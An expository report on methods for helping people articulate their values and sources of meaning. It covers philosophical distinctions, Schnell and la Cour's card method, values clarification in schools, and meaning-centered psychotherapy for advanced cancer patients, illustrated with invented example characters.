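# Methods for helping people articulate their sources of meaning

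## What a source of meaning is, and why people find it hard to state one

A source of meaning is something a person finds worth caring about for more than its results, and without which their life would seem lesser to them. It might be a friendship, a craft, a religion or long walks alone. People can usually name a few of theirs in a word or two, but they find it harder to say what the word covers and what it has to do with how they live. Therapists, psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, chatbot developers have devised procedures to help. Elicitation is the general term for a procedure that gets people to state their values or sources of meaning. The more ambitious procedures aim at articulation, which means putting what matters into words precise enough that the person and others can tell what acting on it would involve.

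"I value honesty" can mean several things, each of which would lead a person to act differently. Suppose Ruth says it, and her friend Dan tells her over lunch that he is about to leave the office where they both work and put his savings into a bakery. He asks what she thinks. If she means that friends owe each other unwelcome truths, she will tell him that the rent he quoted will ruin him. If she means that she does not want to keep up a front with people she is close to, she will admit that she is a little jealous and will miss him, and she may not mention the rent. If she means that she wants people to be able to drop their pretences around her, she will notice that Dan has twice said how sure he is, ask what worries him, and keep her opinion of the rent to herself for a while.

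These can conflict in practice, since a blunt verdict on the rent may well stop Dan from admitting that he is frightened. Someone who knows only that Ruth values honesty cannot tell which she would do, and Ruth may well not know either. *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, which describes the design of a questionnaire based on medical cases, gives two reasons for avoiding bare value words. A single word leaves its meaning open, and naming honesty or fairness tempts people to give the answer that makes them look good. The questionnaire instead uses short descriptions of how a person with the value typically behaves, without naming the value.

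### Goals, preferences, norms and slogans

Part of the difficulty is that people call so many different things values. In the sense that matters for Ruth, a value is a standard a person uses in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, take this definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor and illustrate it with a restaurant. Someone choosing where to meet a dear friend after a long time apart wants a place that is open and that suits an intimate talk. Both are criteria, but only the wish for intimacy is a value, because the opening hours matter only as a means to having the dinner. Values in this sense are narrower than sources of meaning. Ruth's friendship with Dan is a source of meaning, and "can we stop performing for each other?" is a value she applies when deciding how to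 be his friend.

A goal is an outcome that a person can reach and be done with, such as making up with a sister by Christmas. Being honest isn't a goal in this sense, because nobody finishes doing it. Klingefjord and colleagues note that goals often serve values. One goal can serve several values, so an interviewer can't tell from the goal alone which value lies behind it. A preference is a ranking of the available options, such as cheesecake over chocolate mousse, and may change as soon as the person learns more about them.

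The dessert example comes from Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, who discussed these distinctions with Spencer Greenberg in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024). Edelman also separates out social norms, which are expectations that people place on everyone ("Everyone should pick up their trash"), and political slogans. "Defund the Police", for example, shows which side the speaker is on, and Edelman thinks the people who coined it meant it to upset half of those who hear it. Honesty can be a norm, since people want others to be honest because cooperation is difficult otherwise. But some people also prefer how they live and relate to others when they are honest, and would still prefer it if nobody expected honesty of them. Edelman calls this personal layer "sources of meaning", although most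 of what he describes under that name is ways of acting and relating, which are values in the sense given above.

Psychologists often use the word "values" in another sense. In Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which *From Affect to Values* summarises, values are desirable goals that each person ranks by importance. They fall into ten types, including self-direction, power and universalism. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes such values as principles that apply to any situation, unlike norms, which belong to particular ones. That generality helps researchers compare whole populations, but it is most of the problem for Ruth. Edelman instead ties values to contexts. Freedom to follow one's curiosity becomes prominent when the subject is schools, and other values do when the subject is raising a child or interviewing a guest.

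None of these boundaries is sharp. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the line between what people want for itself and what they want for its results is vague, and decline to defend it at length. In the conversation with Greenberg, Edelman calls it a spectrum and puts having a spouse somewhere in the middle, because people care about certain ways of relating that a life companion makes possible and that are very hard to piece together otherwise.

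Greenberg raises a harder case, in which some people would regard their own instant, painless death as horrible in itself, while others would mind only the effect on those left behind. He sees this as a plain difference in intrinsic values, which he takes to be psychological facts about what a person cares about for its own sake. Edelman is reluctant to count the difference until somebody can point to a choice it would make meaningful. His reason is practical. When a value shows up in choices, the person can point to one of them ("that decision meant more to me than others I have made"), and other people have something to check. Greenberg seems right about the psychology, since people surely care about some things they seldom get to choose about. But a method limited to values that appear in choices at least has evidence to work with.

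The distinctions also help translate slogans into values. Edelman restates part of the value behind "My Body, My Choice" as the idea that people have their own information about their own lives and grow by wrestling with their own decisions. He reports that this version is hardly divisive. Greenberg responds that it leaves out the conclusion about abortion, and Edelman agrees. Two people who accept the restated value therefore agree on something real, but on less than the slogan's author wanted.

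### Whether there is an answer waiting

An interviewer who wants to learn a person's values, not hear slogans, still has to decide whether the person already has an answer to give. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 paper, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", begins with two survey questions. One asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy these days. The other asks them to recall the last time in the past month that they tired easily, and to say how much they would have paid to avoid being tired that time. Most people have some idea how happy they are, but hardly anyone has ever put a price on being tired. They will still name a figure if a researcher asks, and it is unclear where that figure comes from.

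At one end of the range of views Fischhoff laid out, people hold ready answers to almost anything a researcher might ask. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1980) had already described this view as an article of faith among those who study judgments of value, and explained that it makes an elicitation procedure a neutral tool for recording feelings that already exist. On this view, a good method asks clear questions and does not influence the answers. A questionnaire may be enough, and anything the interviewer suggests contaminates the answers.

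At the other end, people hold only a few basic values and have to work out an answer to each new question from those. Quick questions are then a bad idea, because they yield whatever the respondent can put together in ten seconds. A good method gives people time, shows them the issue from several sides and helps them work out what their values imply. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, apply this approach to surveys that ask what a wetland or a forest is worth. They want survey designers to act like architects who help build a defensible statement of value, rather than archaeologists who dig one up. Because the interviewer now helps to form the answer, even careful people can't avoid interviewer influence, meaning any change in a person's answers caused by the wording, suggestions or summaries of a human or machine interviewer. They have to balance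 it and measure it.

An intermediate view is that people have stable but partial perspectives. Ruth may be sure that she will not lie to Dan but have no view on whether she should volunteer bad news. A suitable method would be to ask her in several ways, keep the answers that stay the same, and concentrate on the rest. Fischhoff expected firmer answers on familiar issues, which people have had reason to think about and have heard others discuss. A researcher who assumes that people have ready answers will mistake a figure the respondent has just made up for a conviction. If the researcher assumes they have none, he or she may dismiss a conviction because the respondent expressed it clumsily.

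The most famous evidence that people lack ready answers comes from a gambling study. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews this study, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average. Players chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other. Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the sums of money when naming a price. Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect, and eventually did so in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

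A later experiment in the same review is closer to Ruth's kind of question. People chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also put a price on each. 41% chose the air but priced the computer higher. Slovic suggests that people need reasons for a choice, and that the reasons for clean air are nobler. If so, asking people to choose may bring out the values they would like to be seen acting on.

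The experiments prove less about values than they may seem to, because they concern preferences between particular options. A person can be unsure what a bet is worth to her without being unsure whether she cares about her friends. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) themselves say in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people construct specific preferences from more basic values, which does not call the basic values into question. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, on choices that relatives make for patients, makes the same distinction. It says that preferences shift as people learn more, whereas personal values are at least minimally consistent and stable, and the person affirms them as their own. This is a reasonable definition, but it does not show that what a person says in an interview meets it.

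A randomised trial, *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, offers some evidence against the idea that people build their answers on the spot. Researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate about life-sustaining treatment and forced others to answer intuitively. The two groups had similar preferences across four clinical scenarios. The patients may already have had their answers, or both groups may have built the same answers from the same cues because the instruction to deliberate gave patients nothing new to consider. In *Value Awareness*, Fischhoff and Barnato (2019) are pessimistic about the usual approach to such decisions, which assumes that patients will choose appropriately once they have the relevant information. They propose "value awareness" as a different goal.

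Other writers think the difficulty lies in expressing values. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, holds that people have values but lack opportunities to express them. *Value-based requirements engineering*, a paper on finding out what the future users of a software system care about, treats values as tacit knowledge, which people recognise when they meet it but struggle to state beforehand. If Ruth watched someone else at a lunch like hers, she might recognise at once the sort of friend she wanted to be. If that is typical, an interviewer will learn more by asking people to describe specific episodes than by asking them to state their principles.

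Evidence has not settled which of these views researchers adopt. In *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, Burrows and Brown (1991) found that economists, survey researchers, decision analysts and cognitive psychologists each rely on their own discipline's assumptions about what respondents can formulate, and often reach different conclusions as a result. Burrows and Brown did not expect this to change.

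### Taylor on finding the words

Slovic begins his review with a joke, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If values are like the third umpire's pitches, nobody can misstate their own values, and there is no point in asking whether a method gets them right. Charles Taylor accepts much of the third umpire's view but rejects that conclusion.

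In his 1977 essay "What Is Human Agency?", Taylor starts by distinguishing two ways of judging one's own desires. In weak evaluation, a person decides which desire to satisfy first without judging either one to be bad. Someone who is hungry and also wants a swim has to choose between them, but she would do both at once if she could. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desires themselves as worthy or unworthy. Ruth would like to tell Dan that the bakery is a wonderful idea, because then lunch would be pleasant. If she sees this as cowardly, her wanting to say it no longer counts in its favour. Better scheduling will not help her either, because the cowardly answer and the brave one are incompatible by nature. Taylor thinks that no human agent can do without such judgments. Laitinen (2008), in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, explains this claim to mean that a person with no framework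 of strong evaluations would be in a crisis. Taylor calls it an identity crisis, though Laitinen suggests that this label may be misleading.

Taylor builds on this to argue that articulating what matters to us partly shapes it. A person's sense of what is worthy is often confused at first. Suppose Ruth did praise the bakery, and feels uneasy all afternoon. Unlike an itch, her unease is about something, and what it is about depends on how she understands what happened at lunch. If she thinks "I told him something false," she will want to go back and correct the facts. If she thinks "I hid from him," she will want to tell him that she is jealous, and the rent will hardly seem to matter. A different description changes her feeling and the desire that comes with it, whereas describing a mountain doesn't change the mountain. Taylor adds that articulations can still be better or worse, more clear-sighted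 or more self-deceived.

This addition invites the objection that words can't be faithful to something they help to make. If Ruth's value was there in full before she found the words, then articulating it only describes it. If it was not there, then the umpire is right, and whatever she comes to believe about herself is true because she believes it.

Taylor replies that this leaves out the case he has been describing, where something is already there but only half formed, so that putting it into words shapes it without creating it from nothing. Ruth's unease, the occasions that set it off and the people she has admired for years all came before any account of her unease, and an account can fit them well or badly. If she told herself that she praised the bakery out of kindness, she would feel better and stop looking for what was wrong, but she would still be mistaken. Taylor notes that people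 call such errors illusions or delusions, since the false account also distorts what it is about. He concedes that Ruth has no neutral standard to judge by. She has only her deepest sense of what matters, which is itself imperfectly articulated, so every articulation stays open to challenge. In *Sources of the Self* (1989) he adds that people can still compare two accounts by looking at the move from one to the other. If going from "I was kind" to "I hid" clears up a confusion, or lets Ruth admit something she had been screening out, the move is a gain, even if her new account hasn't been shown to be final.

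The reply seems to defeat the claim that any account is as good as any other, but it is less help to someone other than Ruth who is trying to judge her account. Ruth judges whether an account fits by how it strikes her, and the account may have changed how things strike her. A fluent interviewer could offer her an appealing sentence about vulnerability and produce a sense of clarity that has little to do with her life up to then. Taylor's argument also does not guarantee a single best account. "I hid from him" and "I did not give him room to be afraid" might fit that uneasy afternoon equally well.

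### Four tests of a statement

Ruth and her interviewer therefore need checks that do not all run through the same feeling of fit. Suppose the interviewer, after hearing about the lunch, writes: "With people I am close to, I let them see what is going on in me, even when it does not flatter me." (Some interviewers would go on to list attentional policies, the things Ruth regularly attends to in choices of this kind.)

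The simplest check is endorsement, which means that Ruth says the statement expresses what she cares about. Discrimination means that she accepts her own statement and also rejects one written for somebody else, such as "I tell my friends what they need to hear, whether or not they want to." Stability means that she gives much the same statement when someone asks her again later or in another way, for instance by starting from a person she admires instead of a lunch that went badly. Prediction means that someone can use the statement to predict choices that weren't used to write it. The lunch with Dan can't test this, because the interviewer wrote the statement from it. But if Ruth gets a poor review at work and Dan asks how her week was, someone could predict from the statement that she will tell him about the review, whereas "I value honesty" would let them predict at most that she will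 not lie.

A person cannot pass discrimination without saying yes to her own statement, so discrimination includes endorsement, at least at that moment. No other result guarantees another. Ruth would endorse "I value honesty", but so would nearly everyone, so an interviewer learns little from her yes. Experiments on false recognition have examined how easily people say yes to statements that are not theirs. Ruth might pick out her own sentence today because she remembers the phrasing, then say something else in a month. Or she might have repeated "honesty is everything" consistently since she was nineteen without it affecting her behaviour. And "Ruth avoids friction with anyone she sees daily" could predict her conduct better than any sentence she would endorse, even though it describes a habit she might be ashamed of.

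How highly people rate something can be a poor guide to what they would choose. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 adults in family practices, who rated how much various things mattered to them in their care and said which treatment they would want near the end of life. Living as long as possible had a median rating of 10 out of 10, as did being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Some of the ratings had hardly any connection with the treatment people wanted. The paper interprets this as a sign that patients do not see the trade-offs. But patients can coherently want both, and a rating scale never makes them give one up. Under either interpretation, the ratings alone would not be enough to tell what these patients would choose, and even the survey's treatment choices were stated preferences, not actual decisions.

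Failing a test can also mislead. If Taylor is right, a good interview may change how Ruth understands herself, so a different statement a month later might be a better one. Treating the change only as instability would miss this, but treating every change as growth would make the test useless. Failed predictions can mislead too, because people violate values they endorse and may regret it afterwards, as the psychologists Baron and Leshner point out in writing about values that people declare absolute. If Dan asks about Ruth's week and she says it was fine, the forecast has failed, but whether she then lies awake over it is also evidence.

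## Choosing from a list: the Sources of Meaning questionnaire and cards

People who cannot put into words what matters to them may still be able to choose it from a list. The psychologist Tatjana Schnell has built two tools on this idea. The Sources of Meaning and Meaning in Life Questionnaire (SoMe) is a long written test. The Sources of Meaning Card Method, which she developed with the Danish health psychologist Peter la Cour, is an hour-long conversation based on cards with 26 statements from the questionnaire.

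### Where the 26 sources came from

Schnell's list grew out of dissatisfaction with other lists. Researchers who ask people what gives their life meaning, or have them rate areas of life such as work and family, usually find that relationships come first, especially family. Schnell and Danbolt (2023), in *The Meaning and Purpose Scales (MAPS)*, consider such answers superficial. They give the example of a young man who told an interviewer that family celebrations were important to him. When the interviewer asked why, he said that his family were very funny and that they laughed a lot together. When the interviewer asked what that meant to him, he spoke of relaxing and letting his hair down, but also of competing a bit with the others and being challenged, which his first answer gave little hint of.

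In the interview method psychologists call laddering, the interviewer asks what each answer means to the person, and stops when the person can go no further. People often find this tiring but clarifying, according to Schnell and La Cour's *Von der Tiefe im Leben sprechen* (2017), which quotes an interviewee who compared it to tidying up inside one's head. Schnell used laddering in long interviews about people's beliefs, personal rituals and experiences of feeling carried beyond themselves. She also drew on photographs, observation and focus groups, and sorted what people said into 26 sources of meaning.

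Laddering can push people into inventing answers. By the third question, the young man may have been doing this to satisfy the interviewer, which is what Fischhoff would worry about. This does little harm when drawing up a catalogue, which only has to cover the kinds of thing people care about. It would matter much more if the interviewer recorded competition as one of the young man's own sources of meaning.

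Schnell uses "source of meaning" to mean a broad orientation that gives meaning to a person's life when they actively pursue it. These orientations are more general than a particular friendship or craft. The sources fall into four groups, and she divides one of these, self-transcendence, in two.

| Group | Sources of meaning |
|---|---|
| Vertical self-transcendence (devotion to something higher) | explicit religiosity, spirituality |
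| Horizontal self-transcendence (devotion to larger concerns within this world) | social commitment, unison with nature, self-knowledge, health, generativity |
| Self-actualization | challenge, individualism, power, development, achievement, freedom, knowledge, creativity |
| Order | tradition, practicality, morality, reason |
| Well-being and relatedness | community, fun, love, comfort, care, attentiveness, harmony |

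The groups come from factor analysis, a statistical technique that puts together sources on which the same people tend to score high. The groupings depend somewhat on who answers the questionnaire. *Sources of Meaning and Meaning in Life Questionnaire (SoMe)* (Damásio, Koller and Schnell, 2013) reports that creativity, knowledge, development and harmony moved into the horizontal self-transcendence group when 3,034 Brazilians answered a Portuguese translation.

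### What the questionnaire measures

The questionnaire has 151 items and takes about 20 minutes. Respondents rate their agreement with each item from 0 to 5. "Everyone needs clear values to hold on to", for instance, counts towards the score for morality. Ten items concern no particular source. Some measure meaningfulness, a basic sense that one's life makes sense and is worth living ("I lead a fulfilled life"), and the others measure crisis of meaning ("I feel pain from finding no purpose in my life").

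Because these scales are separate from the sources, a counsellor can see that a client is devoted to achievement and knowledge and still finds life empty. Low meaningfulness is also different from a crisis of meaning. Schnell and Danbolt estimate that 18 to 23% of people in Germany report neither meaningfulness nor a crisis, a group Schnell calls existentially indifferent. They are moderately content and no more depressed than average, but they score low on nearly every source. A counsellor might think their short answers show trouble articulating their sources of meaning, when they may have few to describe.

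Internal consistency measures how closely the answers to the items for one source are related, with 1 being perfect. It averages 0.76 across the scales. In the University of Innsbruck's official description of the test, *Sources of Meaning and Meaning in Life Questionnaire (SoMe)*, it ranges from 0.95 for religiosity to just under 0.6 for challenge, individualism and social commitment. So a person who agrees with one item about challenge may well disagree with the next.

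Retest figures are better. Over two months, scores correlate at 0.81 on average for the individual scales and at 0.90 for the broader groups. Over six months, the figures are 0.72 and 0.78. The correlation for crisis of meaning drops to 0.48 over six months, as one would expect if crises pass. These correlations show that people roughly keep their places relative to one another, but one person's five highest sources could still change a good deal. And since respondents see the same printed items both times, the retest doesn't show that they would give the same answer if asked in another way.

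A client's profile also needs careful reading, because it compares each score with other people's scores. A woman can score above average on power because most people reject the items about it, even though she agrees far more strongly with the items about love.

Of the 26 sources, generativity, which means doing or creating things of lasting value, correlates most strongly with how meaningful people find their lives. In the Brazilian sample the correlation was 0.63, followed by 0.58 for harmony, while individualism and challenge were lowest at 0.10. Schnell and La Cour add that people with more sources find life more meaningful, especially if these cover at least three of the five groups. The Brazilians reported their sources and their sense of meaning at the same time, so we can't tell whether creating lasting things makes life feel meaningful or whether people who already find it meaningful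 are readier to create them. The result for harmony may be partly due to overlap, since feeling at one with oneself and others is close to feeling that life makes sense. The correlations also describe thousands of people on average, so a counsellor can't tell from them what matters most to one client or whether to steer that client towards generativity.

Schnell and Danbolt later produced a short form with 23 items and only five sources (sustainability, faith, security, community and personal growth), which they tested on samples totalling 7,500 people. It suits large surveys, but it is less helpful than the full questionnaire for someone trying to articulate what matters, because "community" describes the young man's celebrations about as loosely as "family" did.

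### An hour with the cards

La Cour and Schnell designed the card method for therapy with pain patients, and counsellors and chaplains soon started using it. For each source of meaning, they chose the questionnaire item that represented it best statistically and printed that item on a card the size of a playing card, without naming the source. One card reads, in translation, "It is important to me to achieve outstanding things." Another reads, "There are things that I would call sacred."

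The client reads all 26 cards and sorts them into three piles, with agreement on the right, disagreement on the left and uncertainty in the middle. If the right-hand pile has more than five cards, the client goes through it again and keeps only those of special personal significance. If more than five still remain, the client picks the five most important. Schnell and La Cour want this to go slowly because the statements and the feelings they stir up overwhelm most people on a first reading. By the second round people know the statements and can work out what they think of them, and by the third they can weigh one against another. The limit of five keeps the session to an hour and fits Schnell's finding that 67% of people regard at most five sources as personally significant. The English-language account, *Presentation of the Sources of Meaning Card Method*, has clients choose three to five.

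The counsellor then asks the same five questions about each chosen card:

- What did you have in mind when you chose it?
- Why is it significant to you?
- Has its importance changed over time, and how is it today?
- Are you living in accordance with it at the moment, or does something prevent you?
- What would have to change for it to play a larger part in your life?

Afterwards the counsellor can turn the cards over. In one version of the deck, the back names the source, and the client says whether that name makes sense to them. In another, a symbol on the back marks the source's group, and five cards with only one or two different symbols suggest that the client draws on a narrow range. This depends on how the sources are grouped. Cards for creativity, knowledge and generativity carry two different symbols under Schnell's scheme, but all three would fall into one group under the Brazilian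 results. The counsellor takes notes throughout, sums up the client's priorities and decisions at the end, and gives the client the notes to take home.

An invented session illustrates how much of the result comes from the conversation. Dan, Ruth's friend who plans to open a bakery, sees a counsellor before he hands in his notice. He puts eleven cards on the right, then cuts them to seven and finally to five. He is surprised to have kept "It is important to me to achieve outstanding things." The counsellor asks what he had in mind, and he says a rye loaf. He has baked the same one every Sunday for six years, and last spring it finally came out as he wanted. It matters to him because he could taste the difference, whereas at the office nobody seems able to tell a good report from a passable one, and he is no longer sure that he can. At 25 he would have picked the same card and meant getting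 promoted before his friends. The counsellor asks whether he is living in accordance with it now, and he says that he is on Sundays. Asked what would have to change, he starts to say that he needs the bakery, then stops, because a bakery would mean making 200 loaves by six in the morning, with somebody else shaping half of them.

When they have talked about all five cards, the counsellor turns this one over and reads out "Achievement". Dan dislikes the word because it reminds him of his annual review. They try a few others, and she writes down "doing one thing well enough that I can tell the difference", which Dan says is right. She reads her notes back to him, and he takes the two pages home. He now has a new doubt about the bakery.

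Dan's sentence is far more precise than the card. We can even predict from it that he would turn down a supplier's cheap frozen dough. But the method checks the sentence only by asking Dan whether he agrees with it, and the counsellor helped to word it. His rejection of "Achievement" is some evidence that he doesn't say yes to everything. The 21 cards he left out are weaker evidence, since he gave up several only because he had to stop at five.

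### What users made of the cards

Schnell and La Cour asked 47 adults about their experience with the cards. When rating how worthwhile it had been from 0 to 5, 72% gave it a 5, 17% a 4, and 11% a 2 or a 3. Nobody reported a bad experience or broke off the session. One person said they would have found it embarrassing to talk about such things without the cards. Several found it hard to choose but thought that having to choose had been important. The only complaints made by more than one person were that five cards were too few and that the time was too short. One respondent objected that the method relies heavily on language, and another that people might choose what makes them look good.

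These ratings come mostly from professionals. Of the 47 people, 44 had tried the cards on training courses and only three were patients or clients. Schnell and La Cour also report no comparison with people who had a similar conversation without cards, so the ratings may reflect an hour of attentive questions rather than the cards themselves. People can also find the hour worthwhile even if the statement they end up with is wrong about them.

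Sørensen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning in life after cancer*, examined whether people read the cards as the researchers intend. They interviewed 12 participants in a five-day cancer rehabilitation programme in Denmark about how they understood each statement. All 12 read 19 of the 26 statements as intended. Ten had problems with the spirituality card, six with the religiosity card and six with the reason card. The other four cards had minor problems. Sørensen and colleagues suspect that the problems come more from Danish language and culture than from the experience of cancer, and they recommend that the developers reconsider the wording.

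Religiosity also has the highest internal consistency of any scale in the Innsbruck figures. The two results come from different groups of people, but together they suggest that respondents can answer a set of items very consistently even when some of them understand an item in their own way. A counsellor will discover these individual interpretations by asking what the client had in mind, but not by adding up scores alone.

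### The Personal Values Card Sort

Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for changing a habit such as heavy drinking, has its own card deck. In Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues' *Personal Values Card Sort* (2001), each card has a value word and a short definition, such as "Acceptance: to be accepted as I am" or "Authority: to be in charge of and responsible for others". People sort the cards by importance. In Miller and colleagues' 2011 update, they then identify their five to ten central values, so that they can consider how to reflect these in daily life. The University of New Mexico's instructions for a 50-card version add two blank cards for people's own values. An adaptation, the Urban Indian Health Institute's *Personal Values Card Sort Activity* (2013), has people rank their choices. It says a plain list would also work, but that people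 can move cards around while they compare them.

The glosses settle some ambiguities. Someone who picks "Acceptance" can see that the card is about being accepted, not accepting other people. Ruth would get less help, because the deck's honesty card reads "to be honest and truthful", which fits all three things she might have meant at lunch with Dan. Printing the value word at the top also invites flattering answers, whereas la Cour and Schnell print it on the back and don't reveal it until the client has finished talking about the cards. The deck's blank cards are an advantage, though, because Schnell's clients can choose only from the 26 printed statements.

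The two methods also use the chosen cards differently. A counsellor trained in motivational interviewing will typically ask how the client's drinking fits with the values at the top of the pile. The client may then see a conflict and want to change, even if nobody has worked out what "honesty" or "family" means to them. This may be enough to change a habit, but articulating a source of meaning requires the slower questions that la Cour and Schnell ask about every card.

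### Values clarification in schools

American schools tried to help people choose their values on a much larger scale. In *Values and Teaching* (1966), Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon argued that teachers should stop trying to instil values and help pupils work out their own. Their approach, values clarification, spread widely in the 1970s. Teachers responded to pupils' remarks with short, non-judgmental questions, such as whether they had considered alternatives. They also used written exercises such as "Twenty Things You Love to Do", in which pupils wrote their own list without suggested answers. Pupils then marked which items cost money and which they did alone, and noted when they had last done each one.

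Raths, Harmin and Simon called something a "value" only if it met all seven of their criteria. The person must have chosen it freely, from among alternatives, and after thinking about the consequences of each. The person must also cherish the choice, be willing to affirm it publicly, act on it, and do so repeatedly, so that it forms a pattern in their life. An aspiration or feeling that did not meet all seven criteria was only a "value indicator".

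Dan's devotion to his loaf would probably meet these criteria, but Ruth's honesty might not. If she wants to be open with her friends but regularly hides from them, her openness is a sincere wish that has not yet become a value. This is stricter than ordinary usage, and it leaves little room for people who keep failing a value they hold and regret it each time. But the criteria about action do require evidence from the person's conduct. The fourth question in the card method is also about conduct, but the counsellor has to take the client's word for the answer.

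Public affirmation drew particular criticism. John Stewart argued in 1975 that pupils who must declare their values in front of the class face pressure from classmates, which can undermine the free choice the exercise is supposed to reveal. Other critics pointed out that the criteria concern only how a person holds a value. For example, a pupil who freely chose contempt for others, took pride in it and acted on it every day would meet all seven criteria.

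Alan Lockwood's 1978 review found no convincing evidence that values clarification changed pupils' values or raised their self-esteem, and James Leming's 1981 review was similarly discouraging. Many of the studies had weak designs. They also mostly tested for improvements in the pupils, so they provide little evidence about whether pupils described their own values more accurately after the lessons.

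### Whether the list suggests the answers

Dan would probably never have mentioned outstanding achievements if he had not seen the card. A survey experiment suggests how strongly a list can affect people's answers. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe asking Americans what the most important thing is for children to learn to prepare them for life. Of those given a list of answers that included thinking for oneself, 61.5% chose it, while only 4.6% of those asked without a list said anything of the kind.

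The list may have put the idea into people's heads, or the idea may have been there already and been easier to recognise than to recall. Memory research supports the general point that recognition is easier, since people routinely recognise words they couldn't have produced unaided. But in a memory experiment the researcher knows which words people saw earlier, and can count how often they "recognise" one they never saw. Nobody has a comparable record of what mattered to Dan before he saw the cards. If he warms to a card, he may be recognising an old concern or he may like the sound of a new one, and he would put the card on the same pile either way.

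People who use cards in end-of-life care find that they help conversation. In *Use, usability, and impact of a card-based conversation tool to support communication*, staff in residential elder care said that the printed statements on the DöBra cards gave residents and relatives something to react to and a shared vocabulary. *Values and wishes at the end of life among women* (2026) describes women with advanced cancer who played the Go Wish card game and saw it as an opportunity to articulate what truly mattered to them, though some topics also brought up fear and avoidance. These studies are good evidence that cards make a difficult subject easier to discuss, but they don't show whether the same people would have named the same priorities without them.

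The other half of the objection is that two people can choose the same card and mean different things. Ruth might keep the card about outstanding achievements because her mother had to leave school at 14, and Ruth has always felt that she is studying and working for both of them. On the questionnaire, she and Dan could give that item the same mark. The objection seems decisive against using the questionnaire alone to articulate anything, and Schnell's own example of the family celebrations supports it. It is much weaker against the card method, because the counsellor begins by asking what the client had in mind, so Ruth and Dan would go home with quite different sentences.

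However, the detail that comes out of the conversation may be wrong. Dan's counsellor suggested several wordings, and he chose the one he liked. To guard against this, she could ask him what matters to him before she opens the deck, write down his answer, and let him try his own wording for each card before she offers hers. She could then compare his first answer with the notes at the end to see what the session had added, though she would still have to find out whether the addition was true of him.

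## Guided sessions for people with advanced cancer

An hour with a deck of cards may be enough for someone deciding whether to open a bakery, but people who have learned that an illness will probably kill them may need longer. They may also have already lost some of the sources of meaning they would once have picked. Meaning-centered psychotherapy consists of seven or eight weekly sessions. William Breitbart, a psychiatrist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, developed it with colleagues for patients with advanced cancer who had lost hope and sometimes wished to die sooner. Antidepressants could reverse that wish in patients who were clinically depressed, but doctors had no effective treatment for those who felt that their lives no longer had any point yet were not depressed.

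### Four places to look

Breitbart took his main ideas from Viktor Frankl, the Viennese psychiatrist who survived Nazi concentration camps and wrote *Man's Search for Meaning*. Frankl held that the wish to find meaning is a basic human motive and that life keeps its meaning up to the last moment. He thought that people who find their lives meaningless have lost touch with a meaning that is still there, and that people remain free to choose their attitude to suffering they cannot prevent.

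According to Frankl, people discover meaning in what they give to life, in what they take from it, and in the stance they adopt towards what they cannot change. *Meaning-Focused Therapy*, a guide to treatments in his tradition, lists these three as kinds of value. Breitbart's team added a fourth, based on Frankl's idea that every life has a place in a longer history. The team calls all four "sources of meaning", but this report has so far used that term for particular things, such as a sister or a vegetable garden. In that sense, the four are kinds of source, and they suggest where a patient might look for one.

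Suppose Ruth's mother, Irene, who had to leave school at 14, has pancreatic cancer that has spread. The descriptions in the table follow *Refinement of a meaning-centered counseling program for Chinese patients with advanced cancer* (2025), and the examples are Irene's.

| Kind of source | What it covers | Irene's example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | memories, relationships and traditions that shaped the person, and what they will leave behind | the teacher who came to the house to argue that she should stay at school |
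| Attitudinal | how the person faces limits such as illness and death | telling her grandchildren about the cancer herself |
| Creative | work, hobbies and roles | thirty years of running a school kitchen |
| Experiential | love, nature, art and humour | phone calls in which she and her sister laugh too much to finish a sentence |

### What happens in the sessions

*Meaning-centered psychotherapy (mcp) for advanced cancer patients* (Breitbart, 2016) describes a therapy with a group version of eight 90-minute sessions and an individual version of seven one-hour sessions. In the group version, two leaders begin each session with a short lesson on its theme. The patients then answer a set of questions and discuss their answers.

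In the first session, leaders ask for one or two moments when life felt particularly meaningful. These can be as ordinary as something that got the person through a difficult day. Irene says "my family", as most people in the room would. A leader asks her for a specific moment, and she describes an evening when Ruth, who was eleven, taught her long division at the kitchen table.

The second session is about identity. Patients write four answers to "Who am I?" and then say how cancer has affected them. Irene writes that she is someone who feeds people, and that since the chemotherapy began she cannot bear the smell of frying. A follow-up question can add a lot to these answers. In a real exchange from this session, a man called himself a loyal friend and did not mention his family, and the leader asked whether he had a reason for leaving them out. He said that he had never known his father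 and was not close to his brother or sister, and that the people he worked with, who were in recovery, had become his family.

Patients spend the next two sessions on their history. In the third they describe the memories, relationships and traditions that did most to make them who they are, and may explain where their name comes from. In the fourth they talk about what they are proud of and what they would like to pass on. Irene remembers listening from the stairs while the teacher lost the argument with her father. She would like her grandchildren to know that people can ask to be taught something at any age. (The individual version covers both themes in one session.)

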